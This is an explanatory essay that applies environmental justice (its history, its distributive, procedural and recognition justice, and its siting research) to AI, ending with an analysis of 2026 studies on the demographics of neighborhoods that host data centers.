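# Environmental justice and AI: who bears the harms and who decides

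## What is environmental justice, and why apply it to AI?

Environmental justice means sharing environmental burdens and benefits fairly and giving the people affected a real say in the decisions. A burden is a harm, or a risk of harm, to a person or group, such as dirty air, a contaminated well, or a chemical plant that might catch fire. The term also refers to a social movement that began in the United States around 1980 and to the field of research that developed alongside it. Since 2021, several writers have proposed applying the framework to artificial intelligence. This raises the questions of which groups bear the harms of data centers, AI systems and the work behind them, and whether those groups can influence what values developers train into AI systems and where institutions use those systems.

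### How the field began

In the summer of 1978, a waste hauler and his sons sprayed oil laced with PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals that Congress had already voted to ban, along more than 200 miles of roadside in 14 North Carolina counties. The state dug up the soil and needed somewhere to bury it. Officials looked at 90 sites and narrowed them to a public landfill in Chatham County and a farm near Afton in Warren County, a rural, poor and mostly Black part of the state. Chatham residents pressed their county board to withdraw its offer, and it did. That left the farm, whose owners were facing bankruptcy and sold it cheaply. To save time and money, the state also asked to skip three of the usual safety requirements, including a minimum distance from groundwater.

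People in Warren County fought the plan for four years and lost. When the trucks arrived in 1982, protesters lay down in front of them, and police made more than 500 arrests over six weeks. The state buried the soil anyway and finished detoxifying it about two decades later.

Houston residents had already fought a similar battle. In *Environmental Justice in the 21st Century*, the sociologist Robert Bullard identifies their 1979 lawsuit, Bean v. Southwestern Waste Management Corp., as the first to use civil rights law to challenge the location of a waste facility. They also lost, but the arrests in North Carolina drew national attention, and the federal government's audit office then examined four landfills in the Southeast. Black residents were the majority in three of the four surrounding communities.

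Four landfills are too few to show a pattern. The United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination whose Commission for Racial Justice had joined the protests, paid for a national study. The resulting report, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), reported that race was more closely associated with the location of commercial hazardous waste facilities than any other factor tested. Benjamin Chavis, the commission's director, called this kind of research a departure from the commission's usual method of protest. The report's demands included a presidential order requiring federal agencies to consider how their policies affected racial and ethnic communities. President Bill Clinton signed a similar order in 1994.

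About 1,100 people met in Washington in October 1991 for the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit and adopted the movement's founding text, the 17 *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991). The principles range from the sacredness of the Earth to nuclear testing and military occupation, and many have little to do with where waste goes. Two are relevant here. The seventh is the right "to participate as equal partners at every level of decision-making", starting with needs assessment, so a community could ask whether anyone needs an incinerator before arguing about where to put it. The eighth is that workers should not have to choose between an unsafe job and no job, so the movement was already concerned with workplaces as well as neighborhoods in 1991.

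### Three kinds of justice

Distributive justice is fairness in who gets which burdens and benefits. The complaint that Warren County took in contaminated soil from 14 counties is about distribution. For AI, *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The Netherlands or Belgium gets a steadier grid, but the computing behind it adds to global warming, which falls hardest on people in poorer countries who did little to cause it.

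Procedural justice is fairness in how people make a decision, which depends on who is told about it, who gets a hearing and who can change it. In December 1978, two weeks before the federal hearing on the plan, the governor's administration in North Carolina announced that public sentiment would not deter it from burying the PCBs in Warren County. Hunold and Young (1998), in *Justice, Democracy, and Hazardous Siting*, argue that imposing a risk on citizens who had no part in the siting process is unjust on its face. On that view, the wrong does not depend on whether the landfill ever leaks. An AI counterpart would be an employer who uses software to rank job applicants without telling them or giving them a way to contest the ranking. Even applicants who did better under the software than before would still have this complaint.

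Recognition, the hardest of the three to define, means treating a group's identity, history and knowledge as worthy of respect when making a decision. Suppose an agency calculates the danger of a polluted river from the average American's diet, when the people downstream live largely on its fish. Even if the agency held every hearing the law requires and did its arithmetic correctly, it treated somebody else's way of life as the norm. In AI, van Uffelen and colleagues treat algorithmic bias as a failure of recognition when it reproduces racism, sexism or ageism. A face recognition system whose makers never checked that it works on dark skin would be a clear example.

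In *Reconceiving Environmental Justice*, the political theorist David Schlosberg (2004) brought distribution, respect and participation together for this field. He noticed that academic theories of justice dealt almost entirely with distribution, while the movements he studied also demanded respect and a say in decisions. He drew on the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser. Young had argued in 1990 that theories of distribution compare shares without explaining why the same groups keep getting the worse ones. She attributed this partly to disrespect. When others hold a group in low regard, its members drop out of political life or never enter it, and their lack of a political voice makes it easier to send waste to them.

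David Miller, following John Rawls, argues that recognition is not a separate kind of justice because a theory of fair distribution already contains it, since a person has to count as an equal before anyone can owe them a fair share. Schlosberg replies that this may be true in theory, but in practice distribution will never be fair while some groups lack social respect. He also argues that respect is a relationship between people, which a state cannot hand out as it does housing assistance. His second point seems stronger. The first is a claim about causes, and only evidence from each case can show whether a facility was put where it is because of disrespect or for another reason, such as cheap land.

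### Who sets an AI system's values, and who puts it to use

To answer a procedural question, we have to identify a decision and who makes it. This is easy for a landfill, but an AI system involves at least two decisions, usually made by different parties.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. At that stage, it will continue a threatening message as readily as a recipe. The developer then decides how the model should behave and trains it toward that behavior, for instance by giving it sample answers to imitate, or by having people or another model rank several answers and adjusting the model to make answers like the higher-ranked ones more likely. The values, rules or preferences the developer is aiming for are called the alignment target.

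The values a company wants its model to have are sometimes public. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a long "constitution" describing the character and values it wants Claude to have, and stated that the document directly shapes the model's behavior. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses the text to produce artificial training examples and to rank responses. Anthropic concedes that training does not always produce the intended result. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, points out that the choice of training data and model architecture can also change the model's behavior. Anyone who wanted a say in what a model values would therefore need to influence more than the wording of one document.

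A deployment decision determines whether, where and on whom people use an AI system. The developer makes part of this decision by choosing what to release and on what terms. Whoever buys or adopts the system, such as a hospital, bank or police force, decides the rest. The affected patient, borrower or suspect is usually not the customer and can't take their business elsewhere. Van Uffelen and colleagues write that only designers and investors have decision-making power over systems such as ChatGPT, within whatever limits governments set. That is close to right for the alignment target but too strong for deployment, because many adopters are public bodies that voters and courts can hold accountable, at least in principle.

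### Three kinds of burden

Some of AI's burdens fall on particular places. Models run in data centers, large buildings full of computers that need a great deal of electricity and, often, water for cooling. Data centers also depend on power plants and on mines for the metals in their hardware. Van Uffelen and colleagues describe a pit of potentially toxic mud beside the mine at Silver Peak, Nevada. Of AI's burdens, these most resemble the ones environmental justice research has long studied, because researchers can ask who lives near a data center, just as they can with a landfill. Most of the research on siting comes from the United States, so its findings about race and income may not hold elsewhere.

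Other burdens come from the use of a system or the work behind it. A lender's software rejects a creditworthy borrower. A face-matching program identifies the wrong man. A worker spends the day labeling violent images so that a model can learn to avoid them, or has to keep to a pace set by a program. The people in each of these situations are scattered, and most of them will never meet. For AI, "affected community" therefore has to mean any group whose members bear a burden from a decision, whether or not they live near one another. Such a group is more loosely connected than a county and has no county board to turn to.

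Other risks fall on everyone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on the dangers of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel. The growing concerns that Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights from the report include biological weapons, cyberattacks and deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people). A deepfake usually has a particular victim and so belongs with the burdens of use. An engineered epidemic would spread across county lines, but people without decent health care would presumably fare worse. Similarly, a ton of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet but does more damage in some countries than in others.

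### The proposals to carry the framework over

The earliest of the four main proposals is *From Tech to Justice*, a 2021 essay by Bergmann and Solomun for the AI Now Institute, a research organization. The essay responds to "sustainable AI", a line of work that measures computing's energy use and carbon emissions and tries to reduce them. It accepts that this work is useful but objects that totals of energy or carbon hide the particular people who live with the damage, such as farmers competing with data centers for water. It presents as a model the Center for Community Action and Environmental Justice, a California group that women living near a toxic waste site founded in the 1970s. The group organized people by where they lived, whether or not they owned land there, and by 2021 it was fighting the expansion of an Amazon air hub over both pollution and working conditions.

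Bergmann and Solomun take their remedies mostly from the movement's existing tools. One is the impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects before it is approved, but in their version the people directly affected would develop it. Another is the community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises a community jobs, money or limits on harm, usually in return for its support. They list these in a single paragraph without testing them, so the essay is better read as an agenda for further work.

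Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, turned to algorithmic audits, the checks that outside or in-house reviewers run on automated decision systems. They drew on environmental justice because communities had been contesting polluters for decades and had learned things that the much younger campaign against algorithmic harm could use. They argued that an audit of data and code alone misses how a system changes the life around it, including people's access to water, food and energy, and they drew up questions for auditors to ask. They also recommended letting more kinds of evidence and more points of view into audits and leaving the conclusions open to dispute, giving people a real route to redress, and judging effects in the place where they occur.

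Van Uffelen and colleagues ask, as moral philosophers, when the environmental impact of an AI system makes it wrong to build. They argue that the impact alone does not make it wrong, just as exhaust fumes do not make all driving wrong. They offer seven criteria. Developing a system is just if its benefits outweigh its environmental impact, if it maximizes the benefits for the least well-off, and if it does not push anyone below a minimum level of well-being. Everyone affected must have a voice, and the voices of the most affected must carry significant weight in the outcome. Both the decision process and the system itself must recognize all those affected as full partners in social life and support people's self-respect. Those affected include animals, ecosystems and future generations, who would need somebody to speak for them. They admit that the criteria are vague, and that nobody knows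 how to weigh a hobbyist's enjoyment of ChatGPT against its environmental impact.

Paul (2025) gives the most sweeping version in *Principles for Environmental Justice in Technology*. Her 17 principles, modeled on the 17 in the 1991 text, cover all technology, and she also recasts them as twelve questions for judging a particular project. She asks of technologies "who they serve, who they harm, and who decides". She argues that communities should be able to refuse a technology and that developers should not deploy it where it does no local good. She also rules out supplying the military, prisons or police.

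Paul wants everyone to share the burdens and benefits of technology equally, whereas van Uffelen and colleagues accept an unequal split if it favors the least well-off. Another of her principles is that all information about how a technology works should be free to everyone, though she later softens this to open access "where appropriate". Full openness could increase the risks that fall on everyone, because people who would misuse a dangerous system could also get its plans. Neither her principles nor the seven criteria cover catastrophic risk, so applying the framework to it goes beyond both proposals.

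All four are arguments for using the framework, and none measures who bears AI's harms. The comparison with pollution is also limited. Researchers can draw a circle around a landfill and count the people inside it, but they can't do that for a hiring program, let alone an engineered epidemic. A company can also change a model's values with the next release, whereas a landfill stays where the state built it.

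Van Uffelen and colleagues respond to a related objection, that nobody can trace a particular flood to the training of a particular model. They argue that rough estimates of who gains and who loses are enough for judging whether and how to build a system. That seems fair for those decisions, but a resident seeking compensation or a borrower contesting a loan refusal would need much more exact evidence.

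## What did research on pollution find about who lives near it, and why?

In the United States, people of color and poor people are more likely than others to live near hazardous waste and to breathe dirty air. *Environmental Justice* (Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins, 2018), a review of 35 years of research, treats this pattern as established. Researchers spent much of that time arguing over whether it was real, because different ways of counting people gave different answers. They still disagree about the causes, and a remedy aimed at the wrong cause can fail or make things worse.

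### Why the early studies disagreed

To measure a disparity, researchers choose a hazard, define who lives near it, and pick a comparison group. Each of these choices can change the result.

In a 1987 study, the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice compared zip codes with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities, which take other parties' waste for a fee. People of color made up an average of 12% of the population in zip codes with no such facility, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with two or more facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills. The evidence was weaker for closed and abandoned dumps. Three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with such a dump, but so did more than half of all Americans.

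Seven years later, Anderton, Anderson and colleagues (1994) used census tracts, which are statistical neighborhoods of about 4,000 people, in *Environmental Equity*. They found that Black residents made up a slightly smaller share of the population in tracts with a facility than in tracts without one. Mohai and Saha (2007) point out in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste* that the comparison group had also changed. The commission had compared its zip codes with the rest of the country, whereas Anderton and colleagues looked only at metropolitan areas that already had a facility. This leaves out large areas of mostly white countryside, which tends to make any racial gap look smaller.

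### Counting by distance

Both teams had used the host-tract method, which counts people as close to a facility if they live in the same zip code or tract, and everyone else as far away. Mohai and Saha (2006), in *Reassessing racial and socioeconomic disparities in environmental justice research*, argued that this puts many people in the wrong group. About half of the country's hazardous waste facilities stood within a quarter mile of the edge of their tract, so people across the boundary could live closer than most of the tract's own residents. Tracts with a facility also ranged from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, and in a tract that big most people may live nowhere near the waste.

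Their alternative was to map each facility, draw a circle of fixed radius around it and count the people inside, whichever tract they lived in. Because the census reports population by tract, researchers need a rule for tracts that are only partly inside the circle. One rule is to include the whole tract if at least half its area is inside. Another is to count residents in proportion to the tract's area inside the circle, which assumes that residents are spread evenly across it.

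Suppose a city has ten tracts of 4,000 people each. An incinerator stands in a corner of tract A, which covers ten square miles and is 20% nonwhite. Tracts B and C are just over the boundary, and each covers one square mile and is 70% nonwhite. The other seven tracts are farther away and 25% nonwhite. A circle with a one-mile radius around the incinerator includes all of B and C and a tenth of A.

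| Method | Who counts as near | Nonwhite share, near | Nonwhite share, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host tract | Tract A | 20% | 35% |
| Distance, whole tracts | Tracts B and C | 70% | 24% |
| Distance, shares of tracts | Tracts B and C, a tenth of A | 68% | 24% |

The host-tract method places the incinerator in an unusually white part of the city, but most of its neighbors are people of color under either distance rule.

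In their 2007 paper, Mohai and Saha applied both methods to the same 608 facilities, using 1990 census figures. People of color made up 25.4% of residents in host tracts and 24.2% elsewhere, but 46.2% of residents within a mile of a facility and 24% farther away. The poverty rate was 20.6% within a mile and 13% farther away. After Mohai and Saha adjusted for income, education and occupation, the Black and Hispanic shares of the population helped predict where facilities were when they used circles, but not when they used host tracts.

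So some of the original disagreement was about which areas to examine. According to a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) summary of an earlier research project, hazardous waste sites showed no bias in location beyond that of industrial areas in general, and the neighborhoods next to those industrial areas tend to have more minority residents. Both statements can be true, as in the invented city.

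Studies of who lives within a set distance of a site do not always find a disparity, though. For the 1995 GAO report *Demographics of People Near Waste Facilities*, federal auditors studied the population within a mile of municipal landfills that take no hazardous waste. The minority share was lower than in the comparison area at 73% of metropolitan landfills and 63% of nonmetropolitan ones. Findings about hazardous waste therefore do not apply to every unwanted facility, and researchers have to study data centers separately.

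Findings also depend on the size of the geographic units compared. Banzhaf and colleagues show that in North Carolina, factories with large toxic emissions are often in the poorer census tracts of richer counties. Comparing whole counties would miss this. Baden, Noonan and Turaga (2007) surveyed 110 studies and found that most of those reporting no disparity had used large units.

### From distance to dose

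Distance from a plant is an imperfect measure of exposure to harmful pollution, because plants emit different amounts of different substances. Beryllium in the air, for example, is more than three million times as hazardous as the same quantity of one refrigerant. Researchers have therefore weighted emissions by toxicity and modeled how the wind carries them. According to Banzhaf and colleagues, pollution is still linked to race and income under these better measures.

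Clark, Millet and Marshall (2014), in *National Patterns in Environmental Injustice and Inequality*, estimated the pollution outside people's homes instead of studying facilities. They used 2006 data on nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from vehicles and power plants. The average was 14.5 parts per billion for nonwhite residents and 9.9 for white residents, which they call a 38% gap, measured against the midpoint of the two figures. This is partly because white people are more likely to live in the countryside, where the air is cleaner. But within urban areas, the averages were still 16.4 for nonwhite residents and 12.9 for white residents.

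Exposure to pollution differed more by race than by income. In large urban areas, the gap between the most and least exposed racial groups at the same income was about four times the gap between households earning $25,000 and $75,000 within the same racial group. Clark and colleagues estimated that lowering nonwhite residents' exposure to the white average would prevent about 7,000 heart disease deaths a year. The estimate is rough because they applied the national death rate to everyone.

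### Which came first

Data from a single point in time cannot show whether a neighborhood's population was already like this when the facility arrived or changed afterward. Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2019) group the possible causes into firms' choices of location, households' moves, bargaining between firms and households, and discriminatory politics or enforcement. They conclude that nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

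*Which came first, people or pollution?* (Mohai and Saha, 2015) was the first national study to track neighborhoods over time based on their distance from hazardous waste facilities. Mohai and Saha examined who lived within three kilometers of 319 facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995, using the census closest to each opening as well as earlier and later ones. In every five-year group of facilities, people of color were already overrepresented nearby when the facilities opened. Most of that difference disappeared when the analysis was repeated using the census tracts that contained the facilities instead of distance.

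One weakness is that the sample contains only facilities still operating in 1999. If white neighborhoods were better at getting facilities closed, the remaining facilities would make the original siting look more unequal than it was.

### Discrimination in siting

To test whether companies or officials choose places because of who lives there, Mohai and Saha asked whether race still predicted the location of new facilities after they adjusted for property values, education and occupation. For most periods it did, but the racial or ethnic groups whose share of residents predicted siting changed. They were Hispanic residents in the late 1960s, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the late 1970s, and only Asian residents in the early 1990s. Mohai and Saha conclude that the racial disparity was independent of these other factors for all thirty years. That conclusion is too strong, because neither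 the Black nor the Hispanic share predicted siting in the expected direction for 1971 to 1975.

Been and Gupta (1997) found no significant evidence that the Black share of a tract's population affected its chance of getting a facility in the following decade, but some evidence that tracts with more Hispanic residents in 1970 were more likely to get one. In a companion review, Mohai and Saha (2015) attribute the conflicting findings mainly to Been and Gupta's use of host tracts. Mohai and Saha are defending the distance methods they use themselves, but other researchers use them too. Pastor and colleagues (2001) applied distance methods to Los Angeles and found that race predicted the location of new facilities better than income or other socioeconomic measures.

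An effect of race that remains after these adjustments doesn't prove that anybody intended it. In the early and middle twentieth century, zoning boards put industry in and beside minority neighborhoods, while lenders and real estate agents kept residents from moving to white neighborhoods. A company that builds in an industrial zone today may end up beside the same minority neighborhoods without considering race. Mohai and Saha call this "side-effect" discrimination. It would produce the same statistics as deliberate targeting, so researchers need case histories to tell the two apart. Mohai and Saha review a few reports of overt discrimination in recent decades, including one in Dickson, Tennessee, and many more accounts of housing segregation and racially motivated zoning.

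### Cheap land

A hazardous waste company needs a large plot, good transport links and workers nearby. If it simply buys the cheapest suitable land, it will often end up near poor people, and so disproportionately near people of color.

The evidence that land prices explain the racial gap is mixed. Mohai and Saha (2007) found that average home values in 1990 were about $89,000 in tracts with a facility and $112,000 elsewhere. After accounting for race and occupation, they found in a later study that low property values helped predict where facilities went from 1981 to 1995, but not from 1966 to 1980. Shaikh and Loomis (1999) found that race generally stopped predicting which Denver zip codes got polluting plants after they adjusted for socioeconomic differences, though they used the host-area method. Land prices probably explain some siting decisions, but they do not account for the whole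 racial gap.

### Weak political resistance

Opposition from residents costs a company money through delays, legal fees and bad publicity, so a company trying to minimize costs will look for a place where it expects little opposition. In *Testing for environmental racism*, Hamilton (1995) compared this explanation with discrimination and with differences in what people would pay for a cleaner environment. He examined hazardous waste companies' plans to expand between 1987 and 1992. The zip codes they chose were 25% nonwhite on average, compared with 18% for areas without a net expansion. The likelihood that residents would organize and raise the company's costs best explained the choices.

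Other findings are consistent with the idea that facilities go where residents are less able to resist them. For several periods in the 2015 study, neighborhoods with more managers and professionals were less likely to get a facility. In Los Angeles, Pastor and colleagues found that facilities tended to go where one minority group was replacing another, even if the total minority share stayed the same. New neighbors may find it harder to organize. In Michigan, Mohai and Saha had earlier found that racial disparities in siting appeared only in the 1970s, as public concern about toxic waste grew and white communities became better at keeping it out.

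The effects of race and political weakness are hard to separate. A company can choose a site because its residents are least able to object, without being prejudiced against them. But if past discrimination is the reason they are politically weak, the company benefits from that discrimination. In Warren County, for example, Banzhaf and colleagues note that the area around the landfill was unincorporated, so residents had no mayor or city council to speak for them.

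Economists also suggest that a company might pay a community to accept a facility, and would tend to build where people ask for the least. In theory both sides gain, but poor people may ask for less because they need the money more. The church commission had already objected in 1987 that communities facing unemployment were particularly vulnerable to such offers.

### People moving in afterward

A new incinerator brings noise, smells and lower house prices. Residents who can afford to leave may do so, and poorer people may move in because the rent has dropped. These moves could produce a disparity in who lives nearby even if the company had chosen the site without regard to race or income.

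Been and Gupta looked for such changes around hazardous waste facilities and found little sign of them. Mohai and Saha, however, found that racial gaps widened after facilities opened, as white residents left and Hispanic and Asian residents arrived, while the number of Black residents changed little. For facilities that opened from the mid-1970s on, for which earlier census data exist, these trends were mostly under way a decade or two before the opening. Mohai and Saha infer that demographic change attracted facilities more than it resulted from them. Differences in birth rates may also explain some of the shift, but Mohai and Saha did not fully assess how much.

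For air pollution in general, where people move seems to matter more. Pais and colleagues (2014) followed households from 1991 to 2007. Among households that moved frequently, White households tended to go to successively cleaner tracts and Black households to dirtier ones. Socioeconomic differences did not fully explain this difference.

People only partly choose whether to live near pollution. Cain, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues (2023), in *Recent Findings and Methodologies in Economics Research in Environmental Justice*, describe an experiment in which researchers sent landlords rental inquiries under different names. For homes in areas with little pollution, inquiries under African American or Hispanic names were less likely to get a reply than those under white names. Standard economic models assume that households choose homes by weighing clean air against rent, and don't account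 for landlords who fail to reply.

### Unequal enforcement

Two neighborhoods with identical factories can have different air quality if inspectors visit one more often. The evidence on enforcement is more limited. *Environmental Justice* (2014), a paper on the EPA's website, reports that regulators were more active at large plants, plants that burn a lot of fuel, plants with past violations, and plants in counties where more people voted. The voting result suggests that politics influences enforcement, but it is relevant to race and income only to the extent that poor and minority residents vote less.

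The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows what weak protection can look like. In April 2014 the city, which is majority Black and had a median income about half the state's, switched to river water to save money. State regulators did not test how the water would affect the old pipes and left out the corrosion controls required for a system of that size. Residents began complaining about the smell and color within about a month, but it took 17 months to restore the old supply. Banzhaf and colleagues note that the manager running the city at the time answered to the state treasury, not to residents. They ask whether a richer, whiter city would have got a faster response, which can't be determined from one case.

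### Who causes the pollution, and whether the gap is closing

*Inequity in Consumption of Goods and Services Adds to Racial–Ethnic Disparities in Air Pollution Exposure* (Tessum et al., 2019) compared people's exposure to fine particles, the air pollutant that does the most damage to health in the United States, with the amount their spending caused. White Americans were exposed to about 17% less of this pollution than their consumption caused, while Black Americans were exposed to 56% more and Hispanic Americans to 63% more. This strengthens the complaint about fairness, because the people exposed to more pollution also get fewer of the goods and services that cause it. It isn't evidence of intent, since hardly any shopper knows where the particles end up.

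Exposure to fine particles also fell by about half for all three groups between 2002 and 2015. Currie, Voorheis and Walker (2020), in *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?*, found that the gap in exposure between Black and white Americans had narrowed considerably since 2000. They attribute more than 60% of the narrowing to the Clean Air Act, the federal law that sets national limits on air pollutants. The Act led to larger reductions in areas with larger Black populations.

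Whether this counts as progress toward equality depends on the measure. If one group's exposure falls from 12 units to 6 and another's from 10 to 5, the gap has halved, but the first group still breathes 20% more pollution than the second. Chambliss, La Frinere-Sandoval and colleagues (*Alignment of Air Pollution Exposure Inequality Metrics with Environmental Justice and Equity*, 2024) add that group averages hide the worst-off places. They recommend also checking who lives in the most polluted areas and how exposed the most vulnerable people are. They argue that people whose health is already poor because of discrimination should have cleaner air than average, since the same dose harms them more.

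### What each cause implies for a remedy

In another 2019 review, Banzhaf and colleagues say that identifying the cause is critical to designing an effective policy. If officials or companies choose sites because of race, civil rights law is the obvious tool. It will do less about side-effect discrimination, where the present decision may look neutral but the harm comes from an old zoning map. Correcting that harm requires new zoning and limits on adding facilities to places that already have several.

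If the cause is cheap land, blocking one facility will probably send it to the next cheapest site. Making companies pay for the harm they do, or cut emissions wherever they build, would address the problem more directly. If the cause is weak political resistance, residents need a real part in the decision, along with the lawyers and technical experts that richer communities can already afford. Publishing information is not enough, and Cain and colleagues cite indirect evidence that it can widen disparities, because some communities are better able than others to act on what they learn.

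If people's moves explain who lives near pollution, a cleanup can fail to help the people it was meant for. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2011) found that cleaning up Superfund sites, the contaminated places on a federal priority list, benefited richer households that moved in afterward rather than the households originally exposed. To help the original residents, a cleanup would have to come with tenant protections, affordable housing and action against discriminatory landlords. Even then, old patterns of who lives where can last. Heblich, Trew and Zylberberg (2021) found that temporary industrial and coal pollution explained up to a fifth of neighborhood sorting 40 years later.

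Where enforcement is unequal, regulators can send inspectors based on measured pollution and health risk, without waiting for complaints from the people most used to making them. Although a strict national limit doesn't give anyone a say in where the next facility goes, it can help whatever the original cause was, because it requires the largest cuts where the air is worst. The Clean Air Act helped in this way.

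## Are data centers built in poorer or less white neighborhoods?

Data centers that opened in the United States between 2010 and 2023 tend to be in neighborhoods that are less white but richer than average. Those now in development are mostly going to rural areas, and their neighborhoods are slightly whiter than average. By contrast, both people of color and poor people were overrepresented near hazardous waste. Two national studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on the race of people living near data centers.

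### The two national studies

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) concludes that data centers, unlike other unwanted facilities, are not systematically located in places with lower incomes, more poverty or fewer white residents. It compares the census tracts of 5,105 data center campuses with tracts that have no data center. The campuses come from a commercial dataset and include many that companies have announced but not yet built.

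Samantha Bradshaw and Dhanaraj Thakur reached a different conclusion in the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026). According to Gault (2026), in *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center*, they examined 5,291 data centers and about 81,000 tracts. Compared with a white tract in the same state, the odds of hosting a data center were 2.2 times as high for a majority-Black tract, 2.6 times as high for a majority-Hispanic tract and 4.2 times as high for a majority-Asian tract. Racial disparities persisted after they adjusted for population, income, education, land costs and distance to major transmission lines.

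Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' data, slightly under 1% of tracts got a data center between 2010 and 2023. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 white tracts got one. Their odds are 10 to 990, or about 0.010. Multiplying those odds by 2.2 gives about 0.022 for majority-Black tracts, or 22 in every 1,000. On the same assumption, 26 of every 1,000 majority-Hispanic tracts and 41 of every 1,000 majority-Asian tracts would have gotten a data center.

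So "twice as likely" is a fair description, but only because hosting is rare. Of the 1,000 majority-Black tracts, 978 would still have no data center. If half of white tracts had one, 2.2 times the odds would mean that 69% of majority-Black tracts did, which is 1.4 times the share. Most data centers could also still be in white neighborhoods. In a state with 900 white tracts and 100 majority-Black ones, these rates would put data centers in nine white tracts and about two majority-Black ones.

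### What the first study's own figures show

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues give averages for tracts with data centers, divided into three groups by when the data center opened or is expected to open. "White" means non-Hispanic white.

| Tracts | White share | Median income | Poverty rate | Rural share of residents | People per square km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts, 2010–2023 | 50% | $95,216 | 14% | 8% | 1,534 |
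| Hosts, 2024–2025 | 55% | $112,908 | 9% | 22% | 610 |
| Planned hosts, 2026–2030 | 60% | $91,608 | 11% | 41% | 383 |
| Tracts without one | 58% | about $85,700 | 14% | 22–23% | about 2,080 |

The paper's conclusion fits the columns for income and poverty. On race, it fits the planned facilities but not the older ones. Residents who were not non-Hispanic white made up 50% of the population in the 2010–2023 host tracts and 42% elsewhere, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The paper mentions in its discussion that host tracts were less white on average in most years, but its summary omits this, so someone who read only the summary would overestimate how much the two studies disagree.

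The researchers used 2020 census figures for every tract, so that any trend would come from where new data centers were located and not from changes in the neighborhoods. Those figures describe the residents before a data center due in 2028 arrives, but they describe the neighbors of one that opened in 2012 eight years after its opening. For the older data center, the figures can't be used to separate the company's choice of site from people's later moves.

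### Raw averages and adjusted odds

The raw averages in the table are the right evidence on who lives in host tracts. Bradshaw and Thakur's adjustments test whether race still matters among tracts that are otherwise alike. The raw gap can be small even when the adjusted gap is larger.

Richer American neighborhoods tend to be whiter, so data centers, which tend to be in richer tracts, should have whiter neighbors than average. Until recently, though, their neighbors were less white than average. The raw averages therefore probably understate the racial gap, which should be wider among tracts with the same income.

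Adjusting for transmission lines could hide some of the effect of past discrimination. The two researchers told Gault that data centers often go near these lines for access to power, and that companies often built the lines in majority-Black neighborhoods. If past discrimination affects siting today through the location of the lines, comparing only tracts equally close to a line removes part of that effect.

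Other choices could make the racial gap look too large. Most operating data centers are in and around cities, which are more diverse than rural areas. Bradshaw and Thakur say their results hold despite this. But adjusting for a tract's population does little to distinguish a city neighborhood from farmland, because tracts in both have similar populations. Comparing tracts within one state doesn't solve this either, since a state like Virginia contains both the suburbs of Washington and remote mountain counties. Comparing tracts of similar density, or only tracts within metropolitan areas, would be a better test. The early studies of hazardous waste differed over the same choice of comparison group.

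The high ratio for majority-Asian tracts also suggests that something other than political weakness is involved. The San Jose area, which includes much of Silicon Valley, has 130 data centers and many majority-Asian neighborhoods, but it is not usually considered a dumping ground. Data centers probably went there to be near technology companies. That explanation less obviously applies to majority-Black tracts, so a single explanation for why "communities of color" host data centers may be wrong for some of them.

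### City facilities and country facilities

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from counting different kinds of data centers together. A colocation facility rents space to many firms, while a hyperscale data center is a very large facility built for a single big technology company. InnovationMap's *Your data center is either closer than you think* describes research by Tommy Pan Fang and Shane Greenstein on why the two are built in different places. Hospitals and financial firms often need a colocation facility nearby to get fast connections and comply with regulations. Cloud companies can serve customers from far away, so they can look for cheap land and room to expand.

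Bradshaw and Thakur found that hyperscale facilities are typically not in communities of color, and that most of those with large promised economic benefits are in white rural areas. The other study's figures for planned facilities agree with this. The industry is moving toward larger data centers in less populated areas. Those that opened from 2010 to 2023 had an average capacity of 21 megawatts, compared with roughly 100 megawatts for those opening from 2024 to 2030.

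Seets and Radde (2026) found in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* that 87% of the data centers operating in February 2026 were in urban areas. But of those under construction, planned or on land that a developer was holding for later, 67% were in rural areas.

*Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Ancona, Lauber Bonomo and colleagues, Nature Cities, 2026) covers 4,283 sites, about 3,000 of them operating and 1,200 in development. Of these sites, 73.5% were inside the denser places that the Census Bureau calls urban, which is nearly the share that Seets and Radde's percentages would give for that mix. The study also found that 97.5% of data centers were in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. That share is higher because those areas consist of whole counties and include a good deal of farmland.

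The two groups differ more about the future. In *The Data Center Treasure Hunt*, Porfiri writes that the Nature Cities team's projections to 2050 show data centers continuing to concentrate in existing urban hubs. Those projections are based on population growth. For the next few years, companies' announcements seem a better guide, even though companies will not build everything they announce.

If data centers are built where they have been announced, their neighbors may also have lower incomes than the neighbors of existing centers. Across all US tracts, average income rises as density falls from city to suburb, then drops below about 500 people per square kilometer. Tracts with planned data centers average 383 people per square kilometer. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues find that by 2029 new host tracts will have incomes close to those of other tracts. They also suspect that small rural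 governments have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with a large company. White rural residents could therefore have a complaint about bargaining power that an analysis of race and income would miss.

### Evidence from smaller samples

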